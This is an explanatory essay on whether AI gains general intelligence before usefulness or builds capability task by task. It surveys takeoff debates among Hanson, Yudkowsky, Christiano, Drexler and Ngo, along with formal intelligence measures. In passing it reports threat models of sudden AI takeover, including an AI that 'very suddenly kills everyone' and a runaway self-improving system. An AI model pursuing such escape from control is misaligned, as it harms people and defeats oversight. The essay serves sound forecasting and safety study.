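# Does general intelligence come before usefulness in AI, or is it built task by task?

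## What is the dispute about?

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what an AI system's ability consists of, and therefore about how its usefulness will grow. One camp holds that a system can become generally intelligent, able to learn almost anything, while it is still of little use, and can then quickly become useful for a great many things. The other camp holds that ability is a collection of skills at particular tasks, which developers add bit by bit, so usefulness rises gradually. Many researchers hold views in between.

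### Two systems and one set of books

Picture a plumbing firm with nine employees that needs someone to keep its books. Two imaginary AI systems are on offer, Learner and Ledger.

Learner can play an invented card game decently an hour after reading a page of rules, and it can work out the grammar of a made-up language from thirty sentences. But when it is given a month of the firm's invoices, it posts some of them twice, loses track of which payments it has already matched, and guesses at what a missing receipt said. Someone has to redo the whole month by hand, so the firm would pay nothing for Learner. The firm does pay a monthly fee for Ledger, which reconciles the bank statement, files the sales-tax return and flags the missing receipt, but can't produce a sensible plan for the vans' routes.

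Which one is further along?

On the *general-first view*, Learner is, by a lot. It lacks only mundane things, such as a reliable record of what it has already posted and a tendency to stop when a document is missing. Once somebody supplies those, Learner will do the books, and at about the same time it will plan the routes, write the bid for the school contract and argue with the insurer. The hard part of all these jobs is the same, and Learner can already do it, whereas a better Ledger could still only do bookkeeping.

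People who hold the *task-by-task view* would say Ledger is further along, because it does a job and Learner doesn't. Card games and made-up grammars are tasks too, and Learner has shown skill only at those. Bookkeeping involves many specific details, which somebody has to put in through data or engineering, and then they have to start again for payroll. People who hold this view may also doubt that anything could learn that quickly and still be useless to a plumber. Perhaps a system that good at learning would have been commercially useful in some way years earlier.

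One test is to give both systems the payroll and measure how much payroll-specific data and engineering each needs before the firm would trust it. If Learner needs almost none, the general-first view was right about it. If Learner needs about as much as Ledger, its quickness at card games was mostly a skill specific to card games.

People who plan for advanced AI need some answer to this question. If usefulness grows task by task, governments and firms will see weak versions of most AI capabilities before strong ones. If Learner is the right picture, the year before the big change may look ordinary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls it plausible that powerful AI systems will arrive by 2030, and so concentrates on safety measures that developers can add quickly to current methods. Whether earlier systems will give much warning is a separate question,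 and the answer depends partly on which side of this dispute is right.

### The main terms

*Capability* is used loosely for anything a system can do, and the two camps disagree about what it consists of. *General intelligence* is the ability to do, or quickly learn, tasks for which a system has had no specific training. Researchers have proposed formal definitions but disagree about them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system with general intelligence at roughly the human level or above. *Task competence* is skill at a particular task, gained through training, data or engineering aimed at it.

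Everyday speech does not clearly distinguish general intelligence from task competence. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people call a child intelligent for its capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for competence. An expert who could no longer form new long-term memories would still seem intelligent. Learning and competence are so closely linked in people that the difference rarely matters, but software developers routinely separate them. A company can train a system, freeze it and release the frozen version, which then performs without learning anything more.

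Drexler also treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He argues that a collection of AI services that design, train and test other AI services could have this ability even if no single system in the collection did. If such a collection built Ledger, then a payroll system, then a route planner, finishing each one faster and with less human help than the last, the collection as a whole would be generally intelligent in Drexler's sense, even though it contained nothing like Learner.

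*Usefulness* is a system's practical value, meaning the work it can take over or speed up and what people pay for it. It depends a good deal on things outside the system. If a rival gives away an equally good bookkeeping program, Ledger's price collapses even though Ledger is as competent as before.

A *jump*, or discontinuity, is an advance far above the past trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. If the ratings of the best chess programs had been climbing by 50 points a year and a new program came out 250 points ahead, that would be a five-year jump. AI Impacts' real example is a step in the machine chess record in 2007, worth a bit over five years at the earlier rate. Jumps of more than about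 ten years seem to be rare in any technology; the group had verified about five such jumps.

The measure requires judgement about how to extend the old trend, and it doesn't work when a quantity goes from zero to one. For example, the first scooter of a new brand counts as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, even though the increase is unimportant. AI Impacts therefore excludes such cases and looks for jumps in quantities that people were already trying to improve.

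*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having very large ones. People measure it differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, start it when an AI first comes near the human level. They suggest ending it either when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas, which is a measure of ability, or when AI does almost all economically productive work, which is a measure of usefulness. These two endpoints could be years apart.

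Another common test measures only world output, not ability. Takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the difficulty that AI could advance gradually as a technology but have no major effect on the economy until it was about to transform it. A toy calculation illustrates how this could happen. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output, and its output doubles every year while everything else stands still. After five years AI makes up about 3 per cent of the total, which is easy to overlook. After ten years, still growing at the same rate, it makes up about half.

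### How developers train and test these systems

Much of the recent argument concerns language models, which developers build in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Hardly anybody wants to buy next-fragment prediction alone.

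*Fine-tuning* means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand correctly posted invoices. Developers use it to adapt the model to a particular job or style of answering, and it usually costs far less than pretraining.

*Reinforcement learning* does not need worked examples. The system tries actions, a scoring procedure assigns rewards based on the results, and the algorithm adjusts the system towards actions that lead to high rewards. As Drexler notes, the system receives no reward when it uses its skills after training.

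A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare systems on equal terms. A high score can come from general intelligence or from training aimed at that kind of question, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. A system that does well on a benchmark of tidy bookkeeping puzzles may still do badly with nine plumbers' actual receipts.

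### Three meanings of "in the background"

Learner's quickness is a *background gain*, meaning growth in general intelligence that has not yet made the learner more useful. But people who argue about background gains often mean different things by the term.

Sometimes the dispute is about what happens inside a single training run. A model that spends months predicting text may learn grammar, arithmetic and the logic of double-entry accounts, because they all help with that task. Halfway through the run, nobody is yet paying to use the model. This background learning lasts as long as the training does, and researchers can study it directly by training a model on one task and testing it on another.

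Sometimes they mean a whole field, in which researchers' understanding and prototypes improve for years or decades without yielding a working product. AI Impacts doubts that AI will develop this way, but illustrates the idea with half a word processor, which is not a useful forerunner of a whole one. This hypothesis is called *sudden emergence*, a name credited to Ben Garfinkel. The wiki entry of that title defines it as a run of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a sudden jump to extremely capable ones, and distinguishes it from an explosion of progress that begins only after AGI exists. Writers who predict a "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which of the two they expect.

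Sometimes a released model already has an ability that stays unused until a simple addition, such as a tool or a better prompt, draws it out. This is usually called *overhang*. Suppose Learner could keep the books perfectly well if it had a spreadsheet for recording the payments it had matched. It would become useful as soon as someone connected the spreadsheet, without becoming any more intelligent.

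An argument for or against one of these claims need not apply to another. If experiments proved that text prediction teaches a model arithmetic, that would be good evidence for gains inside a training run. It would be no reason to expect decades of research without a product, since the developer can sell the model soon after the run ends. Similarly, the objection that investors will not pay for years of research with no revenue in sight counts against a long research programme, but hardly applies to a three-month training run that a firm can fund from last year's sales.

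Overhangs are stranger, because they do not require general intelligence. Ledger might have been able to file a neighbouring country's tax returns all along, without anyone having tried it. An overhang shows that a system had an ability people had not discovered. It does not show how the system got that ability, which either camp could explain.

### Two questions that people run together

The dispute is about whether AI capability is general or piecemeal, and whether usefulness follows capability steadily or suddenly. These are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers make sense. They are easy to merge because the best-known positions are that capability is general and usefulness follows suddenly, or that capability is piecemeal and usefulness follows steadily.

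Capability could come from one general ability while usefulness grows steadily, without a sudden jump. Each improvement in Learner might make it slightly better at every job at once. It might save a human bookkeeper an hour a week this year and a day a week the year after, and save the person who plans the vans about as much time.

Capability could also grow piecemeal while usefulness arrives suddenly. Suppose keeping the firm's books takes twelve separate skills, and developers add them to Ledger one at a time, each with its own data and engineering. With eleven skills in place, the firm might still need a bookkeeper to check everything. Adding the twelfth removes that need, and the price the firm will pay for Ledger jumps.

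To decide whether AI capability is general, one has to look at how much work it takes to add each new task. Revenue is only indirect evidence of this, so a sudden rise in what people pay for AI would not by itself confirm the general-first view, nor would a smooth rise refute it.

### Where the argument comes from

The dispute took its familiar form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, they argued mainly about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly ("foom"). Two more essays appeared on 24 February 2018. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thought continuous acceleration more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) introduced AI Impacts' collection of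 arguments for jumps, and said that she found none of them very compelling but was probably missing something. Drexler's report on AI services followed in 2019. In 2020, Richard Ngo distinguished systems that developers optimise for each task from systems that generalise from earlier experience, and in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* he disputed Christiano's account of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Large language models then revived the question and gave people real systems to argue about. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky regarded OpenAI's GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo thought that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum, because a model that has to memorise more and more patterns must at some point start to understand them. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler applied his report to the new models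 four years after its publication, and still treated general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

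## What does each view predict about sudden jumps in usefulness?

Forecasters disagree about whether capability is general and whether usefulness will arrive suddenly, which allows four positions. Yudkowsky and Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, expect general capability and a sudden arrival. Steven Byrnes makes the same forecast in "Foom and Doom" (2025), but for a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, not for language models. Christiano also treats capability as general, but he expects usefulness to rise without skipping any levels. Hanson and Drexler expect many separate competences and steady growth. The fourth position, which combines separate competences with a sudden jump in usefulness, has no well-known advocate, although the case for it is easy to state.

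| | Usefulness grows steadily | Usefulness arrives suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability is general** | Christiano: each system is a little better than the last at most jobs, and the slightly worse ones already change the economy | Yudkowsky, Ruthenis and (for a future kind of AI) Byrnes: developers find something that works in nearly every field, which earlier systems lacked |
| **Capability is piecemeal** | Hanson: thousands of small improvements from many contributors. Drexler: a growing stock of specialised AI services | One missing skill stops a system from doing a job alone, until developers add it |

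These are leanings, and some are mild. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Ngo does not fit neatly into any of the four cells.

### Thousands of small insights, or a few deep ones

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the 2008 blog posts, which start with Hanson's imaginary company UberTool. The company picks a set of tools, each of which its staff can use to improve the others. It spends millions improving them in a closed loop and sells little more than a few minor patents along the way. It reveals itself only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance.

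Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, came closest to trying it. He argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build ever better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in San Francisco. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving those tools.

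Engelbart had the key ideas, and Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped him much. Engelbart lacked the thousands of small insights that build up in a large community of toolmakers and users. Ledger's competence would likewise come from somebody finding and handling many small problems, such as one customer's bank exporting dates in an odd format or another's suppliers putting two invoices on a page.

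Hanson thought of minds in the same way. He believed that most of a mind's power lies in its content, meaning what it knows and the many particular things it can do. His post "I Heart Cyc" praises a long-running project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky believed the power lies in the architecture, the way a mind is organised so that it can learn. He thought a few deep insights into architecture would be enough, because a system built on them could acquire the content for itself.

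Yudkowsky also gave a different explanation for Engelbart's failure, which was that Engelbart's tools did too little to help him build better tools. He wanted to add "recursivity" to Hanson's list of things that let one competitor pull away from the rest. By this he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A better text editor lets a programmer write the next editor a bit faster, but it doesn't change the programmer's brain. An AI that improved how it learns would be improving the ability it uses to make further improvements.

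Engelbart's case fits both explanations, so it can't settle which is right. His team would have stalled whether it had too few small insights or too weak a loop. The explanations differ on what happens when AI systems do a large part of the work of building their successors, which had not happened by 2008.

Drexler agrees with Hanson about what capability consists of, but his forecast includes a powerful feedback loop, so piecemeal progress could be fast. He expects companies to automate one task after another, and argues that the best way to get broad ability is to combine components that each do a well-defined job. Building AI systems is one of those tasks, and automating it speeds up the automation of everything else. This feedback works through a whole industry's tools, so no single system has to rewrite itself. He expects the process to end with services for nearly everything people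 want done, often at a level far above human experts. If somebody then built the kind of strongly self-modifying agent Yudkowsky worries about, the world would probably already have superhuman capabilities.

### Is there one algorithm still to find?

Yudkowsky's position depends on there being only a few deep insights. AI Impacts lays out the reasoning as the "one algorithm" argument. People tend to discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps one. If the technology is also very valuable, each step is a large advance on something people care about. So if intelligence is fundamentally simple, discovering it should cause a sudden jump in usefulness.

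Someone might think the algorithm for general intelligence is simple because it seems to have evolved fairly quickly. Or perhaps the mental operations needed to play Go are most of what a person needs for much other intellectual work, given some way to get oriented in each new field. Or perhaps deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, already is the algorithm and needs only more hardware and some adjustment.

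The last of these reasons undercuts the conclusion. If developers already have the algorithm, they only need to accumulate enough hardware to run it, and people would ordinarily expect that to give steady progress. A new insight can cause a jump only if developers don't have it yet. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes this version, in which a single insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence" and takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond.

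AI Impacts responds to the argument by noting that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have stayed rare. Intelligence might be simpler than anything invented so far, but AI Impacts would want a strong reason to believe that and knows of none. It would find the argument compelling if it turned out both that intelligence is unusually simple among innovations and that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps.

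This seems a fair answer to anyone who is only guessing that intelligence is simple. It is weaker against someone who claims to know something about how intelligence works, because a count of past inventions contains no information about that.

Byrnes predicts a sudden jump. He thinks researchers have not yet found the algorithm for general intelligence, and that it will resemble the way a human brain learns over a lifetime. Once they have it, he expects them to need very little further work to get from systems that look unimportant to systems far more capable than any person. He considers language models a different technology, so their commercial growth is a poor guide to how this one will arrive. This makes his forecast hard to test, because ten years of smoothly rising language model sales would be consistent with it. Evidence against it would be a brain-like learner that sold modestly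 for several years and improved a little each year.

### The claim that general intelligence is all or nothing

Ruthenis goes further than the "one algorithm" argument. He holds that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, with nothing in between, and that systems without it can't transform the world.

Ruthenis compares human thought to a Turing-complete machine, which can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A machine that narrowly misses this condition can never solve whole classes of problems. He thinks human thought is similarly universal, in that people can form a new concept for almost any pattern and then reason with the concept instead of its parts, as when a long run of chess moves becomes a strategy or a crowd of traders becomes a market. Their limits, working memory and speed, are matters of quantity. He adds that any system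 acting in a world larger than its own mind would need the same ability, because it could never know in advance what kinds of things it would have to understand.

He allows that the change might not be visible at once, because the general component might start out small, with little computing power and other parts of the system usually overriding it. From outside, such a system would look much like a very capable one that lacked general intelligence. But he also thinks today's models may have had far more training and computing power than the minimum general intelligence requires. In that case, the first model to acquire it could go from barely general to far beyond human within a few steps of one training run.

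One reader of Ruthenis's essay objected that even extremely simple machines can be Turing-complete, including some with a single instruction. If general intelligence is like that, the reader argued, neural networks may have crossed a sharp threshold decades ago without any dramatic effect. Ruthenis answered that the universal part has to operate on a large stock of concepts and heuristics before it amounts to intelligence. Otherwise, he said, the hand-written AI programs of the last century would have worked.

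That answer somewhat weakens his position. If the universal part is of little use without a large stock of concepts, then the size of that stock also matters, and it can grow gradually.

The same reader noted that people once thought logic, planning, strategy games, language and art each required some core of generality, but engineers then broke these abilities down into parts, as they do with any other technology. Another reader asked why the jump would not stop at or below the human level, since people supposedly have this generality and most of them could not take over the world. If it stopped there, developers could study the new system and correct it. Ruthenis thought they would probably miss the moment and keep training past it.

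Even if Ruthenis is right that full generality is all or nothing, systems just short of it may still be useful. The sum *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … illustrates this. It equals *a*/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1, so the total is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* at 0.8, and 10*a* at 0.9. At 1 it grows without limit. The threshold at 1 is sharp, but a system at 0.9 still gets five times the return of one at 0.5, and somebody would surely pay for that improvement.

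A commenter asked him what the world would look like if he were wrong. He said that animals' minds would be more varied, that people would generalise less well, and that biologists would keep meeting octopuses whose successful behaviour they were fundamentally unable to understand. This is a reasonable test of whether human understanding is universal, but it doesn't test whether partly general minds can exist and do useful work, which is the part of his view relevant to sudden jumps. Because he expects a weakly general system to look like a non-general one from outside, steady progress on every available measure would not be strong evidence against his view until very late.

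### Ngo's spectrum

Ngo's distinction between two approaches to AI doesn't involve a threshold. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task. He compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that engineers still had to adapt separately for lighting, transport and every other use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can take on new tasks with little or no specific training because it reuses what it learned from other tasks. His example was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next word and then did well on other language tasks.

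He calls these the ends of a spectrum, partly because people can divide up tasks in so many ways. For example, DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. If it then had to play against people, whose styles and strategies are different, one could call that a single task, or two tasks with some generalisation from one to the other. The choice hardly matters here because the two are so alike. The forecast depends on how different the eventual work can be from the training.

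Ngo expected task-based systems to go a long way wherever developers can gather plenty of data. He was confident that they would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before generalisation-based systems did, and thought they might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He contrasted these with the job of a chief executive, which includes setting a company's direction, hiring and writing speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the industry, the firm's culture, its competitors, its relations with governments and how all of these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate that much of the world to generate training data, and there are far too few real chief executives for reinforcement learning, which often needs billions of training steps even for much simpler tasks.

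His solution is to train a system on other tasks that have plenty of data, such as following instructions in a simulated world, and let it apply the planning and learning skills it gains to the task that lacks data. He points out that human chief executives learn in much the same way, since most of what they use comes from tasks unrelated to running companies.

Ngo is sceptical of Drexler's forecast for this reason, but they disagree less than it seems. Ngo allows that a "herculean" engineering effort, with help from other task-based systems, might eventually beat people at the executive's job by direct training. That is close to Drexler's industry of services. They disagree about whether task-by-task training or general intelligence would reach that level first.

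In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told Filan that he expected a noticeable and significant ramp-up towards AGI, but found it hard to say whether it would last more than a couple of years. He thought it might well be shorter than the time governments would need to respond, since they took decades to start taking global warming seriously. Someone who thinks general intelligence comes before usefulness can therefore expect steady progress but little useful warning.

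### World output as a test

Christiano expects incredibly powerful AI to appear in a world that AI has already made very strange. One of his reasons is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one. That AI would itself transform the world, producing growth almost as fast as the better one would. The AI before that should have a similar but smaller effect, and so on back through earlier systems.

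To make this checkable, he proposed the test from the first section, which counts a takeoff as slow only if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A companion version requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

Output doubles in a little over 23 years at 3 per cent annual growth, in four years at about 19 per cent, and in one year at 100 per cent. Suppose the growth rate starts at 3 per cent and doubles every year, to 6, 12, 24, 48 and then 96 per cent. The four years from 6 to 48 per cent multiply output by about 2.2, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and Christiano's side wins. Now suppose the growth rate quadruples every year, from 3 to 12 to 48 to 192 per cent. The four years before the 192 per cent year, including an extra year at 3 per cent, multiply output by only about 1.8, so output doubles in one year before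 it has doubled over four. This test counts that takeoff as fast, even though the growth rate quadrupled steadily, without a sudden jump.

The test is about speed and only indirectly about jumps. Its terms also differ from older usage. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom.

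In a live commentary on Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky was willing to argue that world output would not double over four years before it first doubled in one. He expects growth to stay around 5 per cent a year until an AI very suddenly kills everyone. He said his view is usually misdescribed as predicting a jump in growth from 3 to 3,000 per cent a year.

His objection is partly about capability. He accepts that there will be precursors, but not that their effects will be proportionate. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80 per cent slower. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 per cent of the ability. He asks where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also compares chimpanzees with humans, which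 needs a separate section. He thinks the space of possible designs contains a core that generalises very widely, and that developers may reach it before shallower systems have had time to remake the economy.

The other part is about the economy. Designing a vaccine can take a day, he says, and bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. An AI might drive a car perfectly well and still not be allowed on the road. World output tends to stay on its trend for reasons like these, even as the technology improves.

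This second part is a good objection to the test, and it causes problems for both sides. If regulation and slow adoption hold back useful systems for years, output could fail Christiano's test even though AI had improved steadily and broadly, as he expects. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* pointed out that this could happen even without regulators, because AI starts as a tiny part of the economy. A fast result would therefore not show that Yudkowsky was right about a hidden core. The forecaster Tom Davidson avoids some of these problems by measuring the time between AI being able to do 20 per cent of jobs and being able to do all of them, whether or not anyone has let it do them.

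The first part is harder to assess. Yudkowsky presented his scenarios only as counterexamples. They show that precursors can have most of the technology without much of the impact, but not that this is the usual case, and the low base rate of jumps in other technologies suggests that it isn't. He also concedes that, whatever happens, someone will be able to look back and find systems that foreshadowed the final one. So the test has to be whether people were paying for those systems to do roughly the same kinds of work as the final one.

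### One missing skill

Usefulness could also jump suddenly without a hidden core of general intelligence. AI Impacts describes how this could happen when a system's skills are uneven. To replace a person at a job, a system must reach some minimum in every skill the job requires. By the time its worst skill is good enough, its other skills may be far better than a person's. A self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might already be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common.

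AI Impacts thinks this argument fails as a reason to expect large jumps. If it worked, large jumps should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, but such replacements are common and large jumps are uncommon. Besides, a new technology seldom has to replace a person all at once. Drivers have used computers to navigate for years, so cars won't suddenly get better at navigating when they no longer need a driver. But some of a machine's skills can't be passed to a person this way. If a computer reacts very fast but can't yet drive safely, there is no good way to give its fast reactions to a human driver.

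Unlike the jump Yudkowsky expects, a jump of this kind would affect only one job. When developers add Ledger's twelfth skill, the price of bookkeeping software jumps, but nothing happens to route planning or school bids. Those jobs require other missing skills, which developers will probably add in other years. Sudden changes scattered over many jobs and many dates would fit the piecemeal view. If a dozen unrelated jobs instead became automatable in the same few months, that would suggest they had something in common, though it might be as narrow as reliable record-keeping.

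### What an observer could look for

Hanson, Drexler and Christiano expect weaker versions of useful systems to come first. If they are right, whatever AI finally takes over the plumber's books will replace something slightly worse that many firms already use. AI Impacts makes a related argument against those who expect a jump just because developers can run many copies of a finished AI system cheaply. A new audio player is just as easy to copy, but it causes no upheaval because the computers it spreads to already have one that is nearly as good. Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect the system that matters to have no predecessor that is nearly as good, but their view is compatible with other kinds of useful AI being everywhere by then.

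If capability is general, AI should improve across many tasks, no matter how usefulness grows. But simultaneous improvement is weak evidence by itself, because a rich developer can train for a thousand tasks in the same year. Performance on tasks that nobody targeted is more informative. Hanson would expect these tasks to lag until someone works on them.

On almost every view, AI should master tasks with plentiful data early, so we can't use the early order of events to distinguish the views. They differ on tasks where data is scarce, such as running a company. If capability is built task by task, AI should be able to do a chief executive's job only long after it can drive and keep books, and only after a large effort directed at that job. If capability is general, a system with hardly any executive experience could do the job soon after AI can do the other two.

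On Christiano's view, AI revenue should rise for years before superhuman systems arrive, which would provide warning. This is why he says that AI would affect the world more in the years before their arrival under a slow takeoff than under a fast one. Hanson and Drexler would also expect sales to rise during this period, as AI takes on one kind of work after another. Yudkowsky's forecast is compatible with a lucrative AI industry, provided the world economy as a whole stays close to its old path until superhuman systems arrive. Modest growth in world output therefore fits both his forecast and the possibility that powerful AI is still far off.

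The last prediction is about how far one group can get ahead of the rest. Hanson listed factors that widen the gap between the best competitor and the others. One is "lumpy" design, in which quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Information leaks narrow the gap, since rivals copy what succeeds. If AI needs thousands of small insights from a large community, no small project can collect them all in secret, and the second-best developer should stay close behind the best. If a few insights are enough, a small team could find them and get too far ahead to catch before anyone copied it, especially if its system then did the research. But Hanson's list also includes differences in resources, and if a company is a year ahead because it bought twice as many chips, its lead isn't evidence of how many insights intelligence takes.

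## Can general intelligence be measured apart from useful tasks?

On the general-first view, Learner's quickness is real and important even while no plumber will pay for it. Checking that claim requires measuring the quickness without relying on invoices, sales or performance in any job. Some researchers have tried to define it precisely enough to calculate. Others have looked at the test scores of many systems to see whether a single ability seems to explain them.

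### Performance in every possible environment

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed many definitions of intelligence before settling on their own. They consider an agent intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different kinds of environment. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns this definition into a formula.

In their set-up, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Nearly any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent should notice after a while and change its guess.

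The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, which the formula treats simply as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. It makes no difference how the agent works inside.
- μ is one environment, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
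- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, so their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned a reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.4 in the complex one would score 0.1 + 0.0125, or 0.1125. A specialist that earned nothing in the simple environment and the full reward in the complex one would score only about 0.031.

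Legg and Hutter have to weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them. They give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although one polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Complexity here is different from difficulty, because an enormously complicated environment could still give the full reward whatever the agent did.

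The formula ranks Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very simple learner. This learner records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but chess is only one environment and has a small weight in the formula, while the simple learner earns at least some reward in nearly every environment. The formula therefore measures general intelligence separately from usefulness, since the simple learner ranks higher but could not do a useful job such as bookkeeping.

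Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces a given result. A shorter candidate may still be running, and no method can tell in every case whether it will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that estimates can approach the true value as computing time grows without limit. They say this makes it hard to build a practical test from the measure.

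Legg and Hutter also have to choose a *reference machine*, one idealised computer on which to measure all program lengths, because a program's length depends on the programming language. They note that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. That number should be small for sensible machines. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a shift of ten bits changes the weight by a factor of 1,024.

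*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the choice of weighting can distort intelligence scores. In one example, 99.9 per cent of the total weight goes to a single environment, in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Every agent that chooses the right first action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. Leike and Hutter use a similar construction to show that, for some reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

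Leike and Hutter say that researchers should regard these contrived machines as unnatural, but they had no accepted test of which machines are natural. An earlier researcher had tried to find one by calculating which machines can imitate one another with the shortest programs, and proved that the calculation has no stable answer. A test could instead require a machine to be easy to imitate on some standard machine, but researchers would then have to choose the standard machine.

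Ordinary reference machines cause a milder problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few at 100 bits or below. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, too few to describe payroll, so the score mostly reflects performance on tiny abstract puzzles. Someone who doesn't accept Occam's razor also has no reason to give simpler environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this weighting.

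### How much skill for how much experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that his field was testing skill and calling it intelligence. Developers can improve a system's skill at a task without making it more intelligent, either by writing the necessary knowledge into it or by giving it more and more training data.

His example is a lookup table that handles each new situation by finding the most similar one it has stored and repeating the response that went with it. Given enough recorded play, such a table could master any video game while remaining a lookup table. He thought the famous game-playing systems of the time were closer to this than their publicity suggested. After 45,000 years of practice, OpenAI Five beat top human players at a restricted version of Dota 2, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of its public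 release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks, after allowing for the knowledge it started with, the experience it had, and how far the test differed from the practice. He calls the last *generalisation difficulty*.

He measures it by asking how much someone would have to change the simplest solution to the practice problems to get a good solution to the test:

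generalisation difficulty = H(test solution | practice solution) / H(test solution).

H is the length of the shortest program for something, the same quantity Legg and Hutter call K, and the bar means "given". The result lies between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the simplest rule that fits the practice data already passes the test. Chollet's example uses labelled points on a line. The practice points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A program that stored both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the "true" point and 0.65 away from the "false" one. That program is longer, and it keeps information that looked useless during practice.

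Chollet's full measure divides a task's difficulty by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and experience, then averages over tasks, weighting more important tasks more heavily. A system scores well if it handles a lot of novelty with little prior knowledge or experience. Because the measure uses H, nobody can compute it exactly either. Researchers try to approximate it with test tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

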